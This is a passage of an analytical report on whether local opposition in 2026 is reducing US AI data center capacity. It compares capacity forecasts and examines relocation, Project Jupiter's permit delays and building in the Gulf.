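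The most certain part of the forecast is the capacity whose construction is already visible from above. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors count more than 24 GW at 40 campuses where construction is well advanced. Most of these campuses are over half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment outside the buildings. Opponents have few ways left to stop them. The "nearly half" in Davis and Olson's article seems to refer to this 24 GW. If so, it may understate how much capacity is far along, because the firm says several hundred other sites are also at an advanced stage.

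The investor Brad Gerstner thought SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast of 43 GW for 2027 was too high and guessed about 25 GW, calling it a hunch. SemiAnalysis responded by raising its forecast, while moratoria were multiplying. The forecast might have risen further without the moratoria, but any reduction they caused was too small to outweigh the growth.

The IEA is much more cautious than SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports the IEA's estimate that the world has 120 GW of data centers of all kinds and will complete another 120 GW by the end of the decade. That is around 30 GW a year, and completing 50 GW in 2027 would take up over 40% of the 120 GW still to be built. The IEA says shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment moderate its outlook. Its disagreement with SemiAnalysis is mostly about supply chains, and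 it doesn't support the claim that communities are holding the total down.

### What a steady forecast for 2026 leaves open

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells its forecasts to technology companies, energy firms and investors, and in its June article it attacks rival estimates while advertising its own. The firm says it does not disclose its full methods, and it publishes the percentage revisions without the list of sites behind them, so outsiders cannot check how it reached the 1%. However, clients who invest on the basis of the forecast want it to be accurate, which makes it more credible.

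A forecast can also be wrong even if it hasn't changed. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they successfully predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, exactly the figure in the company's guidance. But they wrote this in June, six months before that date, so they had only matched the company's own prediction. Their warning about Core Scientific is better evidence of forecasting skill, because in that case they disagreed with the company.

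In November the firm judged that SpaceX could reach 13 GW of data center capacity in 2027, though it had identified only a little over 9 GW across the company's sites, with 3.6 GW under construction, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. The analysts base this on SpaceX's speed, saying it puts up buildings in four to five months while most competitors need eight to twelve. They may be right, but they are trusting an ambitious company target after criticising others for believing announcements.

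The larger problem is that a county's refusal to rezone land in the spring of 2026 couldn't lower Knuhtsen and colleagues' 2026 forecast, because they place early-stage projects in 2028 or later. The forecast would have stayed flat even if such refusals were going to greatly reduce the capacity delivered in 2028.

There is some evidence that projects now take longer to reach construction. The research firm GlobalData found that projects breaking ground between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 did so just over two years after being announced, compared with about 18 months for those started between 2020 and mid-2025 (IT-Online, *ESG, infrastructure constraints put AI progress at risk*, 2026). Kou's team at BloombergNEF had found no such change in early 2026, but GlobalData's figures extend later. GlobalData lists public opposition among the causes, along with slow grid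 connections and shortages of materials and labour. Developers may also be announcing projects earlier than they used to, which would lengthen the wait without delaying construction.

SemiAnalysis argues that losing some early projects doesn't matter because there are far more of them than anyone can build. This is convincing if the surplus is large and the surviving sites are good enough to replace the lost ones. The size of the surplus depends on how much capacity the industry will try to open after 2027.

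### Forecasts for 2028 and after

SemiAnalysis expects American data center capacity to keep growing through the end of the decade. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the American grid will have no spare capacity for new large customers by 2027, after allowing for the reserves that keep it reliable. From 2028, they expect well over half of new American data centers to use behind-the-meter power. The forecast therefore depends on developers getting air permits, and in many cases gas pipelines, for many private power plants. Air permits and gas pipelines were among the things that delayed Project Jupiter.

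*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the research firm Rystad Energy, provides the most useful independent check, a forecast that discounts each project for risk. Rystad expects developers to open 121 GW of the 300 GW they have announced in the United States for 2027–2030. That includes about two-thirds of the capacity planned for 2027–28 but only a quarter of that planned for 2029–30.

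| Forecaster | Area | Period | Capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | United States | 2026 | 21 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | United States | 2030 | 84 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, October 2026 | Probably the world | 2027 | More than 50 GW |
| TrendForce | World | 2027 | At least 48 GW |
| IEA | World | To the end of the decade | 120 GW |
| Rystad Energy | United States | 2027–28 | About 72 GW |
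| Rystad Energy | United States | 2029–30 | About 49 GW |

The forecasters do not all measure the same thing. For example, TrendForce estimates the power data centers need, while Rystad counts installed capacity. Still, Rystad and SemiAnalysis roughly agree about the United States over the next two years but differ widely after that.

Rystad largely supports SemiAnalysis on opposition itself. About half of the capacity planned for 2027–28 already has a roof or is under construction, and only 16% of the capacity Rystad expects still needs approval. Texas lifted its pause on data center permits in November, and unless the state adopts a new one, Rystad expects a delay of only about 1 GW nationwide. The governor-elect has pledged a new pause, which would delay about 3 GW if it lasted until September 2027. The pauses would delay more than 10 GW only if they then continued for another year. In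 that case the country would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a loss of 4%, and most of the delayed capacity would open by the end of 2030. Slow construction causes far more delay, already pushing nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027–28 past its planned year.

These scenarios cover only temporary pauses. Rystad, like SemiAnalysis, has also already removed most speculative projects from its forecast, so a project that opponents stop early may never appear as a loss in either firm's numbers.

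BloombergNEF also raised its forecast during the backlash. In July 2026 it put American data center power demand in 2035 at 194 GW, up from 106 GW seven months earlier, according to James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. Higher demand doesn't prove that developers will get permission to meet it, but BloombergNEF's analysts already knew about the local hurdles when they raised the forecast.

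The surplus of early projects looks smaller against SemiAnalysis's own growth forecast. If annual American additions grow at a steady rate from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, developers will open about 215 GW in the four years from 2027. That is around 70% of the capacity Rystad counts as announced for those years, and Rystad expects only 40% of that capacity to be delivered. Developers will announce more projects, and some can build quickly. But a forecast of such fast growth makes it harder to argue that the early projects lost in 2026 were all surplus.

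## The case that projects move within the United States

When a community refuses a data center, AI developers lose little compute if the company soon builds it somewhere else. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect that when an experienced company fails to win over a community, its project will usually move to a friendlier jurisdiction or come back with a modified design. If they are right, a refusal mainly delays the compute while the company moves or redesigns the project.

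### How developers move a project

Experienced operators first try to keep a project at its original site. They keep local land-use lawyers on retainer, and some pay for things a town needs. Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leased it to the city for $10 a year.

Companies that expect to lose a vote increasingly withdraw their application before it is held, because a formal rejection would give opponents in other counties something to cite. They can then turn to another site they already control. Knuhtsen and colleagues say operators also drop many sites they never announced, so public counts miss some failed projects and some moves.

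Developers often refile on unincorporated land, which lies outside any city, or on former industrial land, where the zoning may already suit them, because both tend to need fewer approvals. In Pima County, Arizona, which surrounds Tucson, a company could until recently build a data center on unincorporated industrial land without a public hearing or a county board vote, according to KJZZ's *Pima County hears public input on proposed data center rules* (2026). Arizona's property rights laws also make it hard for a local government to deny a project if its zoning code doesn't already say where data centers can go. *New 160-acre data center proposed in Sahuarita* (Cree, 2026) describes a plan for eight buildings on unincorporated land south of Tucson, partly on the site of a former chemical plant.

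Counties can close this route once they notice it, so the first company to use it has an easier time than those that follow. Pima County has paused data centers on its unincorporated land for four months while it writes new rules. Its planners want to confine any data center larger than 25 acres to one industrial zone, which covers about 2.3% of the county, and to require two public hearings and the board's approval.

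A move also uses up a site. If a company puts a rejected project on land that it was holding for 2029, it keeps its 2028 capacity but needs another site for 2029. This has little effect when good sites are plentiful, but only postpones the loss when they are scarce. Land is easy to find in most of the United States, but land with a power supply is much harder to find, and companies such as Lancium and Cloverleaf now sell or lease sites that have a grid connection or will soon get one.

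### What happened after six refusals

No one seems to have studied relocation systematically. The trackers count projects that developers lose, but their public summaries don't show whether those projects moved to other sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe relocation as common but don't list companies that moved projects. The best available evidence is a few well-known cases, which can't show how often projects move.

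| Project | Planned size | What stopped it | Where the capacity went | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Blue, Tucson, Arizona | About 1 GW | The city refused to annex the site, August 2025 | The same site, under county rules | Less than a year |
| xAI, Memphis, Tennessee | $20 billion | Local opposition | Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line | No visible delay |
| Google, Indianapolis, Indiana | About 470 acres | Google withdrew before a vote, September 2025 | No replacement shown | Unknown |
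| Microsoft, Caledonia, Wisconsin | 244 acres | Microsoft withdrew, October 2025 | No replacement shown | Unknown |
| La Osa, Pinal County, Arizona | About 3 GW | Rejection | No replacement shown | Unknown |
| San Marcos, Texas | 200 MW | The city council refused a rezoning, February 2026 | No replacement shown | Unknown |

Project Blue was able to stay on its original site, near the county fairgrounds. After Tucson's city council refused to annex the land, the developer kept it and went ahead under Pima County's rules. Crews were at work there by July 2026, eleven months after the council's vote, though the developer would have needed some of that time for other preparations anyway. Opposition continued, and that July a local recycling business stopped supplying the construction crews with water after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*).

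xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, crossed a state line. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* uses it as an example of a developer that answered local opposition by going to a neighbouring district with weaker protections. The institute points out that the project still affects the same people's air and water. But "moved" is a little misleading, because the company also kept expanding in Memphis, where Colossus 2 grew about fivefold between January and late November 2026. Mississippi gave it additional room, including space for power generation. According to a Reuters investigation cited in KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026), the company installed more than 50 gas turbines in Mississippi without the federal air permits they needed. State officials had let it run the turbines for a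 year without permits. The civil rights organisation NAACP is now suing on behalf of residents, so the company may yet pay for the time it saved.

Any replacements for the sites Google and Microsoft gave up are harder to trace. In the states where hyperscalers withdrew plans in 2025, residents had complained about utility costs, water and changes to the rural landscape, according to Latitude Media. Both companies build in so many places that they could easily make up for one lost site, but outsiders can't tell which later project did so. Microsoft already had a much larger campus under construction in Mount Pleasant, next to Caledonia. Any buildings it adds there might replace the ones it planned for Caledonia, or it might have built them anyway.

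Sometimes another developer proposes a larger project. After La Osa failed, a company called Tombstone Resources proposed a 6 GW campus in Cochise County, also in southern Arizona, which on paper would replace La Osa's capacity twice over. Musk later announced it as SpaceX's Colossus 3. Nothing connects the two projects, and SpaceX might well have wanted the Cochise County site even if La Osa had gone ahead. Colossus 3 also faces opposition. More than 1,000 people had signed a petition against it before the first community meeting, according to KJZZ's *Largest data center proposal in Arizona heads to Cochise County* (2026), and the county's planning commissioners were due to vote on December 9.

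Something similar happened in San Marcos. The city council blocked a 200 MW data center beside a power station, Tom's Hardware reported. Two months later, the county approved Cloudburst's planned 1.2 GW campus in the same area. An AI company looking for space in central Texas may have gained more from the second decision than it lost from the first. But Cloudburst had already broken ground in November 2025, so its campus isn't a replacement for the blocked project either.

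Only the first two projects in the table have an identifiable successor, and both successors are close to the original site. This probably understates displacement, because an AI company that loses 200 MW in one place may lease 200 MW from a different firm in another state, and no one would connect the two. Counting every new announcement as a replacement would overstate it, because the industry would have announced many new projects anyway.

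### Federal land

Developers could also avoid county boards by building on federal land. In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Energy, Interior and Defense departments to make sites available for large data centers, and told agencies to speed up environmental reviews. The Energy Department then named four of its sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October the Air Force invited proposals for data centers on land at five bases. One was Davis-Monthan in Tucson, the city that had refused Project Blue two months earlier.

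The three largest AI data centers, Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene, are all on private land. The Energy Department originally aimed to have data centers operating on its sites by the end of 2027, so it would have had few results in 2026 even if it had kept to that schedule.

A federal lease generally takes a project out of county zoning, but it does not bring electricity to the site. Power lines and gas pipelines still have to cross land that belongs to somebody else. States also keep most of their powers. In most of the country, a state agency issues the air permits for a private company's generators, even on federal land. State law governs water rights, and the state utility commission still regulates the local utility.

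The federal government tried to have the NAACP's case against xAI dismissed, but a federal court refused in October 2026. National Law Review's *What We Are Reading* (2026) concludes that federal support for data centers may not protect them from private lawsuits over pollution.

Congress may shorten the federal part of the process. In November a bipartisan bill that would set deadlines for federal environmental reviews passed a procedural vote in the Senate by 73 to 25. The bill would also make data center developers pay more of the cost of grid upgrades. Whether the House will pass it is uncertain. The deadlines would help with a pipeline that needs federal approval, but they would not speed up state air permits.

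### Behind-the-meter power

Private power plants matter more to the displacement argument than federal land, because SemiAnalysis expects well over half of new American data centers to use them from 2028. A data center that makes all its own electricity can open once its generators are running, without waiting for the utility to study its load and build new lines. The developer can also choose a remote site and tell residents that the project won't raise their electricity bills.

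Texas is the best place for data centers with on-site generation. ERCOT's rules allow large customers to offset the power they use with generation on the same site, according to Latitude Media. In most other states, universal service rules and the lack of a suitable tariff complicate such arrangements. In *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, Kern (2026) argues that the Texas data centers that get built are the ones with their own power and a customer. One example is a Chevron power plant that will supply Microsoft without a grid connection.

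Generators are in short supply, though. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power equipment now typically pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue. So some companies pay to expand the public grid instead. Meta is paying the utility Entergy for an entire power plant, and Oracle is supplying batteries to the Michigan utility DTE to support Oracle's load.

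The extra permits for a private power plant also give more people a chance to say no. These include air and pipeline regulators, landowners along a pipeline's route, and, if the plant needs water for cooling, state water officials.

Texas showed in 2026 that a governor can use air permits to restrict even data centers that don't rely on the grid. In August Governor Greg Abbott effectively froze new grid connections for data centers. Projects with their own power could have continued, but in September he told the state environmental commission to stop issuing air permits for data centers. The commission may not have followed this strictly. According to a report by FracTracker and Public Citizen, it mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects within days, though the governor's office said the commission had approved no permits. The commission resumed normal reviews on November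 16, and the first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. A pause of about two months does little harm to a project that takes years to build.

SpaceX wants to start Colossus 3 on gas turbines and switch to the local electricity cooperative's power once the cooperative can generate the 6 GW SpaceX has requested. Starting on turbines would shorten the wait for power, but the project would still need the state utility regulator to approve its electricity contracts, and state environmental, water and geological agencies to approve other parts of the plan.

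A power plant also does not guarantee customers. The company Fermi designed Project Matador, an 11 GW campus near Amarillo, Texas, to give AI companies land, water and electricity without the usual local politics. Fermi has lost almost 95% of its stock market value in a year and has no firmly committed customer, according to Antena 3's *Eșecul proiectului Matador din Texas anunță o lovitură pentru mogulii tech*, which relays an analysis by the French newspaper *Le Monde*. Some residents still opposed the project because Fermi had made secret agreements for university land and city water, but their opposition was probably not Fermi's main problem. Large technology companies can borrow more cheaply than Fermi and seem to prefer building such sites themselves.

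### Project Jupiter

Most officials in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, welcomed the promised jobs and investment from Project Jupiter. The county commissioners approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for the campus on September 19, 2025, according to The New Mexican's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). State representative Micaela Lara Cadena complained in KPBS's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves* (2026) that the county voted on a proposal people had known about for less than a month. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center later sued, alleging that the meeting had broken the state's open meetings law.

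The campus covers 1,400 acres of desert near Santa Teresa, and the developers planned to supply all its electricity themselves. They publicly scheduled the power plants to be running by the end of 2026. In November 2025 they applied for air permits for two gas-fired plants, with nitrogen oxide limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons a year. At 250 tons, each plant would have counted as a major source of pollution and faced a longer review and stricter controls.

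The state's Environment Department, which had calculated much higher emissions for both plants, thought these limits were too close to the threshold to enforce. The developers also had not decided which turbines to use. For one plant, they listed 34 turbines of two makes and would choose among them based on what they could buy. In March 2026, after more than 7,000 public comments, the department postponed its decision from April to July.

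On April 27 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Oracle (2026) said the switch would reduce nitrogen oxides by about 92% and that the fuel cells would use a negligible amount of water. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the new target at about 37 tons a year, far below the threshold. The switch dealt with the main weakness of the first application, but the department now had a different power plant to review.

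The fuel cells still needed the gas pipeline. Its owner, a subsidiary of the Texas company Energy Transfer, had agreed to deliver gas from August 15, 2026. In January it had asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, for fast-track approval, but the request failed when the company did not settle the objection about historic preservation within 30 days. The State Land Office had already refused a route across state trust land. In the full review that followed, FERC asked for routes that avoided state land, and the company answered under oath that none was workable. SemiAnalysis then moved its forecast of first power from 2027 to 2029.

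The pipeline has since done better than that forecast suggested. The state's land commissioner turned down a second request in the summer, but in August Energy Transfer told FERC it expected to open the line in February 2027, only six months late, according to Source NM's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project* reports that FERC's staff concluded the pipeline would have no significant environmental effects, and that a coalition of 12 states has urged FERC to approve it. FERC's approval might even allow the company to build across state land, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that companies with a federal pipeline certificate can condemn state-owned land.

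New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objects in Source NM's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026) that FERC's staff looked only at the pipeline and ignored the emissions of the data center it would serve. The states that back the pipeline reply that FERC has no authority over the data center. If Torrez is right, FERC may have to do a longer study.

By autumn the air permit had become the bigger obstacle. In August the state's Supreme Court paused the permit case and the project's use of water from a new well (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court pauses Project Jupiter water well drilling*). It let the permit case resume less than four weeks later (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). In October Oracle revised the design again and said the changes would cut emissions by about 35%. The department's lawyers complained that such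 large changes so late meant the application was "not ready for primetime".

The developers had a right to a decision by November 23. According to Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*, they gave up that right because a denial could have forced them to restart the process. They and the department then asked to cancel the hearing due to start on December 7. The department couldn't estimate how long its review would take, and KRWG expected the decision to slip into 2027 (*State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, 2026).

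Part of the dispute is technical. Bloom estimated emissions by testing one 65-kilowatt fuel cell and multiplying the result by 37,800. A lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, argues that this would greatly magnify even a small error in the test. Opponents also ask why the revised plan includes 2,462 MW of fuel cells when the campus would use only 1,600 MW. A site without a grid connection needs some spare units for breakdowns and maintenance, but 862 MW is a large reserve.

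Meanwhile, builders kept working on the data center because it doesn't need the air permit. They still hadn't started on the power plant in mid-October, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026). By November, the campus had finished buildings that had no electricity.

In September Oracle responded to the delay by sending a force majeure notice to Blue Owl, the investment firm that owns the developer STACK. Companies use such notices when events beyond their control make it hard to meet a contract. Reuters' *Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say* cites a person familiar with the notice, who said Oracle blamed delays in getting power to the site and that the project was a year behind. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*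 reports that Oracle wants protection from rent payments if construction delays affect the planned 2028 launch, but says it is not leaving the project. Blue Owl said all the companies involved remained committed.

The notice worried lenders and investors. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, and that equity earns a lower return until the campus is complete. Reuters found that the notice was also coming up in talks to finance other data centers, including a campus for OpenAI in Ohio. If lenders begin to charge more when a project's permits are unsettled, the trouble in New Mexico could slow projects in places where nobody objects. However, interest rates were also rising, and lenders were already uneasy about how much the industry wanted to borrow.

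Because of the delay, a less friendly administration will decide on the permit. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large data centers on her first day in office, and state legislators are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months. When Lara Cadena and three colleagues proposed one in July, other lawmakers told them it had no chance, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). By December the idea had the support of Nathan Small, who chairs the House budget committee and was an early backer of Project Jupiter. A pause on new projects may not apply to a campus that is already standing, but Haaland will also have a say in who runs the department that decides on its air permit.

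Opponents caused part of the delay, but Oracle's repeated redesigns also took up much of 2026. Oracle made the changes at least partly because regulators and residents had objected to the earlier plans, so the two causes are hard to separate.

### Which moves take months and which take years

Local opposition delays a developer that already has land and power by months. Project Blue lost less than a year because a different government already had authority over the same site. A hyperscaler that can switch to another prepared site may lose even less time, until it runs short of such sites.

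Starting again on new land takes years, even in a county that welcomes the project. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that a project can take more than four years after the land is bought. A supportive county board cannot shorten the queue for the grid. Federal land currently has the same problem, because a lease replaces the zoning vote but the developer still has to find power.

How long behind-the-meter power takes depends mostly on the state. In Mississippi, xAI ran turbines before it had permits for them, and in Texas, the freeze on air permits lasted about two months. In New Mexico, the delay is at least a year, according to Reuters' source. If SemiAnalysis's forecast of 2029 is right, the delay will be one and a half to two and a half years longer than Oracle told investors to expect in June.

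A late refusal is also harder to work around than an early one. A company that loses a rezoning vote has spent money on lawyers and land options but can still build elsewhere, whereas Oracle's partners cannot move finished buildings out of Santa Teresa. OpenAI could still put the chips meant for Jupiter in another data center, but it would need one with enough spare power, and very little American data center space is vacant.

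## The case that projects move abroad

Even if every American county refused data centers, AI developers could still get their compute by building in other countries, provided that foreign governments let them build quickly enough. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) presents the financial model behind the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of what delays cost, and uses it to compare the same data center in ten countries. It concludes that speed matters more to the data center's owner than cheap electricity or tax breaks.

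### What a year of delay costs

The modeled data center draws 100 MW and runs on Nvidia's GB200 chips. A hyperscaler pays for it out of its own cash, earns about $10 an hour per chip at first, keeps the chips busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add up twelve years of costs and revenues, plus what the business would be worth at the end, and discount future money by about 6% a year after inflation. They run the model once for a data center that waits for a grid connection and once for one that starts on its own gas generators, then average the two results. In the United States, the average is about $10 billion.

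They then change one assumption at a time:

| Change to the American data center | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Delay of six months | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Delay of three months | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Electricity matters little because it costs less than 5% of revenue in the model. About 80% of the initial cost is computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour don't save much either.

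Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting. At a 6% discount rate, receiving $10 billion one year late reduces its present value by about $566 million, which is close to the model's figure. The cost to an AI developer could be higher, because the model values computing at its rental price and leaves out what a company loses if a competitor trains a better AI system first.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes 22 months to start running in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Before allowing for the war with Iran, a data center is worth the most in the UAE, 3.5% more than in the United States, which ranks second. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

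There are several reasons to doubt that a year of local opposition could be enough to send a project abroad. One is that the estimated times usually start when a company announces a project or begins construction, so they leave out most of the earlier work on land and planning permission. American communities usually refuse projects during that earlier stage. A developer that loses a vote in Indiana and goes to Finland has to find land and get permits there before the period covered by the Finnish estimate begins.

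The ranking also compares national averages, but a developer delayed by a year in one county can try another state, such as Texas, before it looks abroad to a country such as Finland. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves attribute America's speed to developers' freedom to choose friendly states, so the United States would fall to fifth only if opposition slowed projects in those states too.

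Small differences in revenue could also change the ranking of the countries. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the data center's value, so a revenue gap of roughly 2% would cancel the UAE's lead. The model assumes equal revenue everywhere, although its creators found that cloud prices in most of the countries varied within a 10% band. They have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States. For data centers on India's grid, they relied mainly on two projects by the same company.

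### How much the Gulf has built

The largest foreign alternative is in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit, the U.S. and UAE governments announced a 5 GW campus led by the Emirati AI company G42. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies.

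Only a small part of the campus is close to opening. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that the developer, Khazna, had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and was installing equipment inside. In August, Khazna still expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports a larger first phase of 500 MW, also due by the end of 2026. The 200 MW figure is more credible because it matches the two buildings and most other accounts.

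Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, wants 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), but construction is still at an early stage. Humain and the developer DataVolt started work on the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, around the start of September (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). In October, Humain was still seeking a contractor for a site in Riyadh (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)).

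| Project | Announced | Under construction | Operating in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | First 1 GW, with 200 MW well advanced | None confirmed; 200 MW due by the end of the year |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW | 100 MW | None; first capacity due in late 2027 |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | None | None |

Humain does have money and a first foreign customer. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, opening in phases from the last quarter of 2027 (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*). In November the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain. A Saudi government fund agreed to lend up to $667 million (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*). The loans would pay for chips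 drawing about 25 MW and for grid works that could eventually support up to 1 GW. The grid works could help Humain expand quickly later, but Oxagon and Riyadh will supply very little of the 1.7 GW it wants in 2027.

If all 200 MW in Abu Dhabi opens on time, it will be about 1% of the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2026. The full 5 GW campus would equal about 13% of the 38 GW that Bernstein classified as stranded in North America in June. However, the two governments announced the campus before most of the American moratoria, so it isn't extra capacity that makes up for them.

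### What holds the Gulf back

American companies need their government's permission to export the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf, so a host government that can offer land and electricity immediately may still have to wait for chips. To get access to Nvidia chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The agreement therefore supports construction in the United States as well as the UAE.

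The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that the country had received its first batch of chips and that more were on the way (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In Saudi Arabia, Humain has agreed with Nvidia on up to 84 MW of systems with about 27,000 chips. Installation of only 14 MW is due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, with the rest to follow from mid-2027.

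Physical security became a more obvious problem in 2026. The war with Iran began in February, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target and published a map of its location. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, when Reuters described the new plans for the Stargate campus.

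Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising it. Stargate UAE would go ahead with more protection, but the government would probably spread the remaining 4 GW across several sites. Officials were considering air defenses and underground buildings. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42 said work was going as planned, and Khazna said the conflict had not delayed deliveries because its equipment was already on site. That explains why the first buildings stayed on schedule, but later buildings will need equipment that has yet to arrive.

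Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a shorter and a longer version of the war, and acknowledge that both are guesses. In the shorter one, construction takes six months longer, buildings and other non-computing items cost 10% more, and the owner pays 0.5% of the initial investment each year for war insurance. This is enough to remove the UAE's advantage, leaving its data center worth 1.7% less than the American one. In the longer version, the delay is a year, the extra costs double, and the UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

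The Gulf may also lack the electricity to replace American sites on a large scale. The Abu Dhabi campus alone could eventually use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the Gulf countries' combined generation at just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of America's. Opposition and other obstacles have stranded 38 GW of data centers in North America, although many of those projects were never likely to be built. Running that much capacity around the clock would take about 330 terawatt-hours a year, or about two-fifths of the Gulf's 2023 output.

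### Training models or running them

Even if the Gulf gets chips and power, developers may use the region for only part of their work. During a large training run, thousands of chips continuously exchange intermediate results, which is fastest when they are close together. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* points out that splitting the Abu Dhabi campus would lower performance for such runs and add cost and delay. Distance between chips matters much less when they answer separate requests from users.

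Public descriptions of the campus are mostly about running models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. The Emirati ambassador said the campus could serve about half the world's population. Neither statement rules out training, and a gigawatt at one site would be enough for it. But a dispersed campus would be a poor replacement for the largest American training sites.

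This limits displacement less than it may seem to. If OpenAI serves its Asian and African users from Abu Dhabi, it can use more of its American chips for training. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the time a request spends travelling is not yet important for most AI services, so users rarely notice the extra distance. Total compute could keep growing through construction abroad while training stays in the United States. That works until the American sites are too small for the next training run or privacy laws stop a company from sending its customers' data to the Gulf.

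### Whether opposition has sent any project abroad

There is no documented case of a company moving a data center abroad because an American community refused it. Thakur (2026), in *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection*, comes closest to claiming this. He says moratoria are sending billions of dollars to places such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf, but he doesn't trace any American project to a foreign site. He writes for Blackridge Research, which sells information about construction projects.

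One of Thakur's examples is evidence against a move abroad. When Microsoft gave up its site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, it said it would look for another in the same part of the state. Thakur also includes West Texas among the places that benefit, and says it has more capacity under development than Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have under construction.

Foreign projects usually have explanations other than local opposition in the United States. OpenAI's representative for the region says its talks with the UAE began in 2023 and concerned whether there would be enough chips and energy to meet demand (WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026)). That was well before the wave of American moratoria. Google, which has a huge market to serve in India, has announced a 1 GW data center hub in the state of Andhra Pradesh. Some countries require companies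 to process certain data within their borders, so developers would have to build there even without opposition in the United States. Humain has set aside 50 MW for an unnamed American client, but nothing connects that client to a project refused in the United States.

The lack of a documented case doesn't prove that nothing has moved. A hyperscaler plans its investments globally, and could approve one more building in Finland and one fewer in Ohio without saying why. If this were happening on a large scale, the American share of construction should be falling. Thakur reports that the Americas accounted for 80% of global development activity, and that planned capacity there rose from 46 GW in 2024 to 191 GW at the end of 2025. Those figures predate most of the moratoria, so they would not show a shift that began in 2026.

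### Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

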